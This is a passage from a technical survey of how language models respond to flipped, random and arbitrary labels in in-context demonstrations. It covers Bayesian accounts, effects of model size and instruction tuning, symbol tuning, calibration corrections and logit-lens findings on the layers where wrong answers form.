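| Correct | Both | Gain | Gain, mainly in large models |

Even the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 points above guessing with eight randomly labelled demonstrations. With only 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with unrelated labels as with correct ones. With 32, the largest models were more accurate with consistently paired meaningless symbols than with randomly paired real label words. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels grew with model size and prompt length, which supports two of the reasons that Kossen and colleagues gave for the small effect in 2022.

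Random-label scores are an imperfect measure of recognition. A large model might recognise tasks better than a small one but also lose more by learning from the random pairs, and the two effects could cancel, leaving scores flat across model sizes. It is also unclear what counts as learning. A model that works out that "1" marks the good reviews has learned a new name, but it may still be using a distinction between good and bad that it learned in training. Pan and colleagues concede that what they measured could be an advanced form of recognition. Kossen and colleagues' test on private messages is better evidence of learning something new.

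Some evidence from inside models suggests that the two abilities are distinct. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identified different attention heads for each. The recognition heads attend more to the demonstrations' labels, and the learning heads attend more to the new question.

### Competition during pretraining

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, studied how the two abilities develop during pretraining. They ran the random-label and unrelated-label tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals. They counted it as competition when one score rose and the other fell between neighbouring checkpoints, both by more than a point. They defined the intensity of competition as the loss divided by the gain, so if recognition improves by 4 points while learning drops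 by 2, the intensity is 0.5.

All eight models in the main comparison showed some competition, a few in more than half of the intervals. Models with more intense competition tended to finish pretraining with lower accuracy on correctly labelled prompts (correlation −0.591). In the Pythia family, which has the same training setup at every size, larger models generally had less intense competition, though it started earlier.

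I expect two scores that fluctuate independently to move in opposite directions about half the time, so how often these scores did so is weak evidence that one ability suppresses the other. A correlation of this size across eight models would also arise by chance about one time in eight. The practical result is more convincing. Wang and colleagues combined the checkpoint best at recognition with the one best at learning, and the pair could beat a single model with more than twice as many weights. So a model's final checkpoint is often not its best at either ability.

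### The prompt as evidence about a hidden task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a reason why models can recognise tasks. Most documents stick to one subject and format. A model predicts the next word of a short biography better if it infers from the earlier sentences that the text is a biography, where a nationality often follows a name. The researchers call this hidden property of a document its concept. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", the model likewise infers that nationalities follow names, and answers "Polish".

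In this account, the model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

By Bayes' rule, the weight P(concept | prompt) is proportional to P(prompt | concept) × P(concept). Each demonstration changes P(prompt | concept) but not the prior, P(concept).

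Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, a model's answers approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. The main condition is that each example reveals more about the concept than the unnatural jumps between examples obscure. They also trained small models on artificial documents generated from five concepts. These models learned from examples in the prompt, and did better with more and longer ones. Models trained on documents from a single concept could not learn from examples in the prompt.

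A post from the Stanford AI Lab applies the account to random labels. An ordinary classifier trained on random labels would learn nothing useful. For a model that only has to identify a familiar task, however, the pairing of inputs and labels is just one source of evidence. The input text, the set of labels and the format still indicate the right task.

### A worked example

Flipping the labels changes only which label goes with which input, and leaves the other evidence in place. Suppose that the imaginary learner from the previous section has a prior that favours the normal rule by only 1,000 to 1, and that each label still changes the odds between the normal and swapped rules by a factor of 9.

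| Flipped examples | Odds, normal to swapped | Probability of the swapped rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 111 to 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 12.3 to 1 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 1.4 to 1 | 42% |
| 4 | 1 to 6.6 | 87% |
| 5 | 1 to 59 | 98% |

The fourth flipped example reverses the answer. The first two have almost no visible effect, although they change the odds as much as the third and fourth do.

Random labels still cancel out on average, but individual prompts can mislead the learner. The learner switches whenever wrong labels outnumber correct ones by at least four, which happens in 14% of prompts with eight random labels and 38% of those with 100. Random labels therefore do more harm in long prompts, even to a learner that weighs every label correctly.

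One wrong label among eight should do no harm. Compared with having no examples, seven correct labels and one wrong one multiply the learner's odds in favour of the normal rule by 9⁶, to about 531 million to 1.

The speed of the switch can also depend on how much weight the prior carries, not just on the prior odds. *Beyond the Black Box* (Dalal and Misra, 2024) describes a learner that estimates how often each label occurs, starting from a prior that counts as a certain number of earlier observations. In the paper's calculations, two such learners both begin with a 97% probability for the old label. After three examples with the new label, that probability falls to 9% for the learner with the lighter prior and to 49% for the one with a prior ten times heavier. If real models work like this, we can't infer from a model's confidence without demonstrations how many flipped labels would change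 its answer.

### Wrong answers that help before they harm

The learner in the worked example can only choose between rules it already has. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) analyses a Bayesian learner that can also adjust a known task to fit the examples. With few examples it mostly picks the nearest familiar task, and with many it moves towards whatever rule the examples follow. This implies that adding more examples with wrong answers can first raise accuracy, by showing which task is meant, and then lower it.

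Lin and Lee found this pattern in GPT-4. They gave it examples of "biased addition", an altered version of addition, and scored its answers both as ordinary sums and by the altered rule:

| Examples | Correct as ordinary addition | Correct by the altered rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

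Two examples of the altered rule raised GPT-4's accuracy at ordinary addition by 41 points, presumably because the prompt barely indicated the task without them. GPT-4 switched to the altered rule between four and eight examples.

They also repeated the random-label test with more than 32 demonstrations, using models that accept longer prompts. Error rates rose once there were enough random labels, so the flat accuracy that Pan and colleagues found up to 32 demonstrations doesn't continue indefinitely.

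### Predicting when a model switches

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea of accumulating evidence into a formula and fitted it to real models. The study, which first appeared in November 2025, also used activation steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. For flipped labels, the formula is

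log (P(flipped rule) / P(normal rule)) = b + γN^(1−α) + am

Here N is the number of flipped demonstrations and b is the log of the prior odds. The number γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly additional demonstrations lose their influence. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m, and is zero without it. The model switches when the right side passes zero, which happens at

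N* = (−(b + am) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

In the worked example, b = −6.9 (the log of 1/1,000), γ = 2.2 (the log of 9) and there is no discount or steering, so N* is 3.1 and the fourth example causes the switch. If α is 0.5 instead, N* rises to 9.9 and the switch takes ten examples.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. One task was Financial PhraseBank with its three labels permuted. They fitted the formula to the results for some steering strengths and used it to predict the results for others. The predictions correlated at 0.96 with the probability the model gave to the flipped label.

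This is good evidence that the formula describes the switch, but weaker evidence that the model performs Bayesian inference, because the formula has four adjustable numbers, the researchers fitted it to averages over many prompts, and the held-out results came from the same task. Bayes' rule also doesn't supply the discount α, which the researchers added because earlier studies had found diminishing returns. A Bayesian learner that treated the examples as independent evidence would give the hundredth flipped label as much weight as the first.

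The same formula fits a different kind of inference. In the study's main tests, the demonstrations answered questions about personal attitudes in the character of, say, a psychopath or a narcissist, and the model gradually took on the same character. The average correlation in these tests was 0.98, and the model needed far fewer examples than with flipped labels. So a good fit can't show whether a model given wrong labels has inferred a new labelling rule or inferred that a certain kind of author wrote the examples.

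### Careless author, relabelled task or copied label

If a model infers that the prompt's writer is careless, it should predict more mistakes of every kind. Its accuracy should then fall as the share of wrong labels rises, and in a task with three or more labels its errors should spread over all the wrong ones. If it infers that the task has been relabelled, its errors should match the new rule, its accuracy in a two-way task can fall far below chance, and random labels should do much less harm than flipped ones. If it copies labels from similar demonstrations, one wrong label on a demonstration that closely resembles the question should matter more than several on unrelated inputs. Tasks with at least three labels can separate carelessness from relabelling, and Halawi and colleagues' ratio for permuted labels uses this. But copying also produces the same errors as relabelling, so detecting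 it requires varying how closely the demonstrations resemble the question.

Krishna Kumar's results on two three-way tasks allow a rough test of the first distinction. Both tasks, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These are the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after eight flipped demonstrations, with the last column calculated from the other two:

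| Dataset | Correct label | Label given by the flipped rule | Remaining wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 58.9% | 27.0% | 14.1% |
| SNLI | 53.9% | 23.8% | 22.3% |

On MNLI, more errors follow the flipped rule than don't, as expected if the model is relabelling or copying. On SNLI, the errors split almost evenly, which looks more like the model is confused or has inferred that the prompt's author was careless. The same model may respond to wrong labels differently even on two similar tasks.

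In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of copying in eight models with up to 40 billion weights. They placed the test question, with a wrong label, among six demonstrations. On tasks the models recognised, accuracy was lower than with no similar demonstration. Smaller models tended to repeat the wrong label, while larger ones more often relied on what they had learned in training. On tasks the models did not recognise, they copied the similar example's label whether it was right or wrong. So copying seems to explain the most when the model has no useful prior.

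Zhao, Fu and colleagues measured recognition by applying the logit lens at the label positions and checking how highly the task's name ranked among possible tokens. In a prompt that paired countries with their capitals, "capital" ranked first at layer 17, but it ranked far lower when "foo" and "bar" replaced the cities. In a colour task, changing the label of "lime" from "green" to "gold" also lowered the rank of "color". Wrong labels may therefore weaken recognition itself, which the simple division between the two abilities leaves out. The measure is imperfect, though, because "Berlin" suggests "capital" whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

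### Evidence against the Bayesian account

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the examples carries no information. Suppose a model is given the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts that the next patient has a 60% chance of recovery. If it then generates results for 49 more patients and makes a prediction for the hundredth, that prediction should still average 60% over many repetitions, because the generated results add no information.

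In three experiments with artificial data, Falck and colleagues found violations of this property in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short generated sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. They conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The experiments don't establish whether the Bayesian account is still a fair approximation for a prompt with a few demonstrations, where the model doesn't generate long sequences.

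Order effects are a problem even in short prompts. In the small models that Xie and colleagues trained, accuracy differed by 10 to 40 points between orderings of the same four examples. Kossen and colleagues found that large models tend to follow whichever labelling rule came last. A Bayesian learner could do this if it expected the rule to change partway through a prompt, but an account that allows any such expectation is hard to refute.

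The account predicts averages well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used it to derive a formula for how GPT-2 models improve with more examples, and the formula was as accurate as existing ones. But Kossen and colleagues found that confidence in flipped labels levelled off below confidence in correct ones. In the worked example, by contrast, enough flipped labels would make the learner as confident in the swapped rule as it could ever be in the normal one. Bigelow and colleagues' discount slows the growth of the evidence but never stops it, so it doesn't explain a permanent gap either.

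New tasks are another difficulty. Xie and colleagues' small models failed on concepts missing from their training, yet the Stanford AI Lab post describes GPT-3 almost perfectly learning an invented task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a model might build unfamiliar tasks from familiar operations such as swapping. Such a model could then follow the flipped rule by judging sentiment and swapping the labels, even if it had seen no reviews labelled that way in training.

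A single wrong demonstration can lower a real model's accuracy considerably, even though the calculation above implies that one wrong label among eight should be harmless. This is the conflict most relevant to everyday prompts.

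## Model size, instruction tuning and flipped labels

In the first systematic test of flipped labels across model sizes, Wei and colleagues found that larger models were easier to sway. Small models mostly kept giving the usual answers, while some of the largest gave the opposite label on most questions. If demonstrations have to outweigh a model's prior, one might expect the reverse, since a larger model has learned more about what "positive" and "negative" mean.

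### Flipped labels in five model families

The researchers tested GPT-3, with 350 million to 175 billion weights; InstructGPT and Codex, two OpenAI families of unpublished size; and Google's PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion weights. They also tested Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM after instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions). Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, or 32 for a task with two classes, laid out as "Input" and "Output". On six two-class tasks, the researchers flipped a growing share of the demonstration labels, from 0% to 100%, and scored the models' answers against the true labels.

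The InstructGPT model text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels completely, it would have averaged about 10%. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. The small models lost only a little accuracy and often stayed above 50%.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues therefore count it among the "small" models, which makes the claim about size partly circular. Weakness at the tasks better explains GPT-3's result. On two of them it did no better than guessing even with correct labels, and a model can't reverse classes it can't tell apart. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison, since its three sizes had the same training data and method.

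The effect of flipped labels also depends on the task. When models sorted sentences into subjective and objective, flipped labels lowered the accuracy of every model, including the small ones. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Models may associate the words "subjective" and "objective" less strongly with particular sentences, which would leave a weaker prior to overcome. This explanation is doubtful, because *Learn to Select* found that reversed labels did less harm on this kind of task than on reviews.

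### Why a mid-sized model fails to flip

A model might keep its usual answers because it can't learn the pairing of inputs and labels, or because it learns the pairing but its prior outweighs it. Wei and colleagues separated these possibilities by replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar". Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost much more. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM did no better than chance with 8 and 62 billion weights but well above chance with 540 billion. The largest Codex model scored over 80%, and the two smaller ones did no better than chance.

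Almost every model followed unrelated labels better than flipped ones. The gap was widest for mid-sized models, reaching 74 points for text-curie-001 on film reviews. That model could evidently learn from the prompt which label went with which class, so its prior must have kept it from following the flipped labels.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) separates the influence of the label words' meaning from that of the demonstrations inside models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. It compares paired prompts with correct and flipped labels, measuring the margin by which the model's score for one label word exceeds its score for the other. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose the true label leads by 5 points after correct demonstrations and trails by 1 point after flipped ones, giving margins of 5 and −1. Half their sum, 2, is the part that follows the meaning of the words,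 and half their difference, 3, is the part that follows the demonstrations. The answer flips when the second part is larger than the first. A bigger model could therefore flip more easily even if its prior were stronger, as long as its response to demonstrations grew faster.

### A theory of why size matters

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The tests covered five binary classification tasks, with 1,000 test prompts per task and 16 demonstrations per prompt. As the share of flipped labels grew, the small models' accuracy stayed roughly level and seldom fell below chance, while the large models' accuracy dropped sharply.

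Their explanation is that small models have room only for the most important features of the input, while large ones also pick up minor features and the noise that comes with them. They proved this for a very simple attention model that predicts a number from several input features. If a smaller model tracks r features, including all the useful ones, and a larger model tracks r′ features, the larger model's extra error is about

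(r′ − r) / M × (S + σ²)

Here M is the number of demonstrations, S is the strength of the real signal and σ² is the amount of random error in the labels. Tracking eight unneeded features adds (S + σ²)/2 to the error with 16 demonstrations and (S + σ²)/4 with 32. If some of the extra features are useful, the larger model also gains from them and may do better overall.

This explains why random errors could do more harm in a large model, but it doesn't explain the effect of flipped labels. The simple model's prediction is a weighted sum of the demonstrated labels, so reversing the sign of every label reverses the prediction, whatever the model's size. A theory of flipped labels also needs a prior that favours the normal rule over the reversed one. The simple model has no such prior, because its training tasks include both rules equally often.

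### The effect of instruction tuning

Even with every label flipped, Flan-PaLM did not fall below chance at any size, though plain PaLM did. Instruction tuning also made the models better at learning labels unrelated to the task. With these labels, Flan-PaLM with 8 billion weights beat the plain version by 9.6 points on average and by 28 points on film reviews, but did 23 points worse at sorting subjective from objective sentences. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both a model's ability to learn pairings from the prompt and its reliance on prior knowledge, but strengthens the reliance more.

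The conclusion may not extend to all instruction tuning. Text-davinci-002, one of the InstructGPT models that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, had one of the largest drops in the experiment. The researchers did not compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, because they could not tell whether the two families started from the same models.

A comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports the PaLM result. In Krishna Kumar's tests with eight flipped demonstrations, the base model scored lower than the instruction-tuned model on six of eight datasets, including film reviews (37.4% versus 47.4%) and hate speech (34.6% versus 53.7%). It scored higher on the other two, by less than a point on one of the inference datasets and by 10 points on one set of paraphrases. Shi and colleagues also found that flipped labels affected base Llama models at least as much as chat models.

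### Why small models sometimes follow flipped labels

Other experiments found substantial harm in models that Wei and colleagues would call small. Halawi and colleagues reported these average calibrated accuracies across 14 datasets:

| Model | Weights | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 1.5 billion | 54.2% | 42.0% | 12.2 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 |
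| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 61.7% | 45.2% | 16.5 |

GPT-J lost far more than the larger GPT-NeoX. GPT-J was also better with correct labels, so it had more to lose.

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two studies measured different things. Wei and colleagues tested whether accuracy falls well below 50%, which shows that a model has reversed its answers, while Halawi and colleagues measured how much the wrong labels lowered accuracy. A model that drops from 90% to 55% has lost a lot of accuracy but hasn't reversed its answers. The 37.4% for GPT-J can't be compared with the 50% threshold either, because eight of the 14 datasets have more than two labels. On those eight and a toy dataset with three labels, GPT-J chose the flipped rule's label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it had at the start, which suggests that it was partly copying the rule.

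Calibration could also account for some of the difference. Suppose flipped labels make a model rank good reviews below bad ones, but the model favors "positive" so strongly that it gives every review that label. Its plain accuracy is then 50%, and its calibrated accuracy is much lower.

The number of demonstrations explains less. Halawi and colleagues found that the gap between correct and flipped labels tended to widen as they added demonstrations, but their maximum of 40 is close to the 32 that Wei and colleagues used. It matters more for the newer models in Krishna Kumar's tests, which never saw more than eight. These are the scores on the film reviews of SST-2:

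| Model | 8 correct | 1 flipped | 2 flipped | 4 flipped | 8 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 78.5% | 83.4% | 66.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.5% | 86.6% | 76.4% | 68.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 64.7% | 52.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 87.3% | 87.0% | 80.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B, instruction-tuned | 84.2% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 73.5% | 66.9% |
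| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 93.1% | 90.1% | 85.0% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

In every row, accuracy was still falling when the test stopped at eight demonstrations, which is too few to show how low it would have gone.

### The semantic override rate is always zero

Krishna Kumar tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight datasets and concluded that models of this size cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every experiment. The paper defines it for prompts with flipped labels as

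override rate = P(answer = true label and answer = flipped label)

The experimenter makes every flipped label differ from the true one. No answer can match both, so the rate is always zero. It therefore gives no information about the model, which would score zero whether it adopted the flipped rule perfectly, ignored the demonstrations or guessed at random.

With only eight demonstrations, the base Llama model's answers matched the flipped labels 62.6% of the time on SST-2 and 65.4% of the time on hate speech. This partial flip contradicts the conclusion that models of this size cannot follow the new rule at all. PaLM's lowest accuracy corresponds to a match rate of about 69%, with 32 demonstrations.

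The other figures show that flipped labels confuse models more often than they make them follow the flipped rule. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 79.3% over the eight datasets with correct labels and 52.8% with flipped ones. On AG News, where models sort articles into four topics, the model with flipped labels gave the correct label 43.9% of the time and the flipped rule's label 20.8% of the time. It gave the other two labels 35.3% of the time, an average of about 18% each, so it hardly preferred the flipped rule's label to the other wrong ones.

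The prompts may have contributed to this. Each began with an instruction, such as one to classify the review's sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", that contradicted the flipped demonstrations. Wei and colleagues used a simpler layout with no such instruction, and a model may follow flipped labels more readily when nothing else in the prompt contradicts them.

The paper also reports that its pattern doesn't depend on size between 1 and 12 billion weights, but the Gemma results suggest otherwise. Averaged over the eight datasets, flipping the labels lowered accuracy by 15 points for the model with 1 billion weights, 12 points for the one with 4 billion and 25 points for the one with 12 billion. Three models from one family can't establish a trend, but the largest was clearly the most affected.

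The claim that demonstrations only refine what a model would have answered without them fits the film reviews but fits QQP poorly, a task that asks whether two questions mean the same thing. On the film reviews, 89.8% of the answers after correct demonstrations matched the zero-shot answers. On QQP, correct demonstrations raised accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%, and only about a third of the right answers matched the zero-shot answers. Even flipped demonstrations raised accuracy on QQP, to 71.6%. Lin and Lee saw the same effect with altered addition in GPT-4, and in both cases the examples probably made the task clearer.

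### Hundreds of demonstrations

Models are more likely to follow flipped labels when the prompt contains more examples. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) flipped the labels on Financial PhraseBank and reported that very long prompts can override a prior that short ones can't. Bigelow and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 47.4% in Krishna Kumar's experiment, and found that it came to prefer the flipped labels when given enough examples. More examples can therefore overcome the limit it showed at eight demonstrations, although Kossen and colleagues found that confidence in flipped labels levels off.

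Some tasks remain hard even for larger models. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2, with 27 billion weights, lists of steps such as "Take 7 steps. Turn around." and asked whether someone following them would end up at the starting point. In the flipped version, the right response was "No" if the person returned and "Yes" otherwise. The model did very badly with demonstrations alone. It had to solve each puzzle before reversing the answer, and an error in either step could make its response wrong. It did much better after fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights), especially when the training prompts contained demonstrations.

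### Models that are not transformers

In a transformer, a wrong label can affect the answer only through attention heads. State-space models such as Mamba have no attention heads and instead keep a fixed-size summary of the text, which they update token by token. Hybrid models combine the two designs.

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* compared three transformers, two state-space models and two hybrids, all with about 1 to 1.5 billion weights. When 0% or 25% of the labels were correct, adding demonstrations lowered accuracy in all three designs. When 75% were correct, adding demonstrations helped every model except Mamba2 and the hybrid Zamba2, which also gained little from fully correct labels on tasks such as sentiment and hate speech. Most of the change came within the first eight demonstrations.

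All seven models also did better on the flipped rule with demonstrations than without them, and the transformers improved most. So wrong labels can mislead a model without attention heads, though the effect was weaker in this comparison. The results don't show that any of these small models reversed its answers on most questions. A model that scores 30% against flipped labels without demonstrations, then guesses at random when given them, would rise to 50% without learning a new rule.

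### Training models to follow the demonstrated labels

In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) tried to undo the effect of instruction tuning. Instruction tuning lets a model ignore the demonstrations, because the instruction and the label words already make the task clear. They removed the instructions and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words and strings of letters, so the model had to use the demonstrations to work out which label went with which input. They trained Flan-PaLM this way on 22 datasets with about 30,000 labels, none of them flipped.

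The training still transferred to flipped labels. Accuracy measured against the flipped rule rose by 26.5 points in the model with 8 billion weights, 33.7 points at 62 billion and 34.0 points at 540 billion. All three models started far below chance and ended near it on average. After training, they followed the flipped rule more often than not on a few datasets, but on a typical dataset the prior weakened only enough to make them about equally likely to follow either rule. The effect on flipped labels grew with the proportion of this data in the training mix.

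After the change, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 63.9% to 57.6% on prompts with ordinary labels and an instruction, while the larger models improved by 1 to 2 points. On prompts with unrelated labels and no instruction, every model improved, by 5.5 to 11.1 points. Wei, Hou and colleagues suspect that a small model overfits to the new data and loses some of its earlier knowledge.

In *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024) adjusted the output probabilities without changing the weights. They had noticed that the subject matter of the demonstrations could influence GPT-J's predictions. The model labelled an article about video games "business" after four examples mostly about business and "sports" after four related to sport, though both sets had the same labels in the same order.

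To correct for this, they treat each demonstration in turn as the question, keep the others in the prompt and record the probability of every label. They do the same with the demonstration's words in random order. Averaging these probabilities over all the demonstrations gives an estimate of the lean that the prompt creates, and they divide the model's probabilities for the real question by it:

score(y) = P(y | demonstrations, question) / average of [λPᵢ(y) + (1 − λ)P′ᵢ(y)]

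Pᵢ comes from the intact demonstration and P′ᵢ from the shuffled one. The weight λ is normally 0.5. The division is the same as in Zhao and colleagues' calibration method, but this method estimates the lean from the demonstrations instead of from a string with no content.

On 27 datasets, this correction raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 with ordinary labels and from 0.40 to 0.49 with unrelated ones. But if a model still gives good reviews higher odds of "positive" than bad ones, the correction can't make it follow flipped labels in a two-label task, because that requires reversing the ranking. For a given set of demonstrations, the correction removes a lean towards one label by multiplying the odds of "positive" by the same number for every review, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

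### When following wrong labels is an error

These researchers describe similar behaviour in different terms. Wei and colleagues call learning arbitrary labels a form of true symbolic reasoning and treat the failure to follow flipped labels as a limitation of small models. Halawi and colleagues treat the same response to incorrect examples as harmful imitation, and Shi and colleagues consider it a lack of robustness. The experiments can't settle whether a model should follow such examples, because that depends on what the user wants.

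If a company defines "positive" as "contains a complaint we need to act on", a model that keeps using the ordinary meaning is wrong. Demonstrations can also correct a bad prior. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models, which take images as well as text, on questions where the picture contradicts the answer that training favours. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and the largest models were still improving between 16 and 32 demonstrations. The larger models gained more on these questions than on simpler ones, so the examples did more than show the answer format. A model unaffected by any demonstration that contradicted its prior would lose this benefit.

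In other cases the user wants the ordinary answer but has supplied bad examples by accident. Halawi and colleagues give the example of programmers who prompt a code model with insecure code, which leads it to write more insecure code. The model has inferred the task correctly but has also copied the mistakes.

The prompt sometimes contains enough evidence to tell an accident from a deliberate rule. If someone who mislabels one review in ten labels 32 of them, the chance that all 32 are wrong is 10⁻³², so ordinary carelessness is an implausible explanation for a fully flipped prompt. But a spreadsheet with its "positive" and "negative" headings swapped would produce the same prompt as a deliberate change of meaning, and only the user who made the deliberate change wants flipped answers. A written instruction can resolve the ambiguity. Without one, symbol tuning makes a model more useful to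 that user and less reliable for the user with the faulty spreadsheet.

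## How the wrong answer forms across layers and attention heads

A model that calls a bad review "positive" after flipped demonstrations may never have worked out the right label, or it may have worked it out partway through its layers and then replaced it. The final answer is the same in both cases, so Halawi and colleagues tried to tell them apart by reading predictions from the model's intermediate layers. They tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion weights: GPT-J, GPT2-XL, GPT-NeoX, an instruction-tuned version of each, four Pythia models and Llama-2-7B. They used 14 standard classification datasets and a toy one called Unnatural, where the model sorts words such as "onions", "hockey" and "horse" into animals, sports, and plants or vegetables.

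With 40 demonstrations, random labels lowered GPT-J's calibrated accuracy by 15 points and half-wrong prompts by 12, compared with 28 for flipped labels.

On tasks with more than two labels, the rate at which GPT-J gave the flipped rule's label doubled over those 40 demonstrations, and GPT-J came to give this label more often than the others. A switch from correct answers to guessing would explain some of the increase, because it would make every wrong label more frequent, but it would not explain why this label became more common than the others.

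### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the residual stream after a middle layer ℓ instead of the last one:

scores at layer ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of the answer. LayerNorm rescales the stream, as it does before the model's final output. W_U is the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The allowed label with the highest score is the answer the model would give if the later layers added nothing to the stream.

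Take the review "A waste of an evening". Suppose that after layer 16 the score for "Negative" is 2 higher than the score for "Positive". If we consider only these two labels, the lens gives "Negative" a probability of 88%. The remaining layers then raise "Positive" by 3 relative to "Negative". "Positive" finishes ahead by 1, with a probability of 73%, and the model answers wrongly. (This ignores the rescaling.)

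Halawi and colleagues measured calibrated accuracy at every layer because raw predictions from early layers are noisy. Without calibration, early accuracy was close to chance on some datasets, but most datasets still showed the pattern described next.

### Critical layers and overthinking

In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or flipped labels. It then diverged sharply, continuing to rise with correct labels and falling with flipped ones. The researchers define the critical layer as the first layer where this accuracy gap reaches half its final size.

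In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It came at about layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Within one model, the split came at nearly the same depth for tasks as different as classifying hate speech and news topics, which suggests a common mechanism.

Halawi and colleagues use the term "overthinking" for cases where a middle layer's prediction is more accurate than the final answer. With flipped labels, GPT-J did better after 16 layers than after all 28 on all but one of the standard datasets. Accuracy across layers followed similar curves with random and half-wrong labels. For each model, they report one layer where stopping early helped, and on how many of 16 tests stopping there beat the full model. The tests are the 14 datasets, Unnatural and a version of the film reviews with the labels "A" and "B".

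| Model | Stopped after layer | Tests where stopping helped (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J, instruction-tuned | 17 | 13 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-tuned | 7 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned | 32 | 11 |

Neither a larger model nor instruction tuning seems to prevent overthinking, but the evidence for the last four models is weak. If stopping early made no difference, a model would still do better on at least 11 of 16 tests about one time in ten. The chosen layers also follow no obvious pattern, and if the researchers picked each one after seeing the results, the counts somewhat overstate the benefit of stopping early.

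The result also depends on the prompt's wording. For GPT-J on the film reviews, accuracy with flipped labels rose and then fell with ten of the 15 prompt formats tested. Four did not show this pattern, and one gave poor accuracy even with correct labels.

### How much stopping early recovers

These counts don't show how large the improvement is. Halawi and colleagues also report average accuracies for three models after removing the late layers, or only the attention heads or only the feed-forward blocks in those layers. They removed everything after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The figures below come from subtracting those averages, in points of calibrated accuracy:

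| Model | Lost to flipped labels | Recovered by removing late layers | Only late attention heads | Only late feed-forward blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 28.1 | 10.3 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT2-XL | 12.2 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | 16.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

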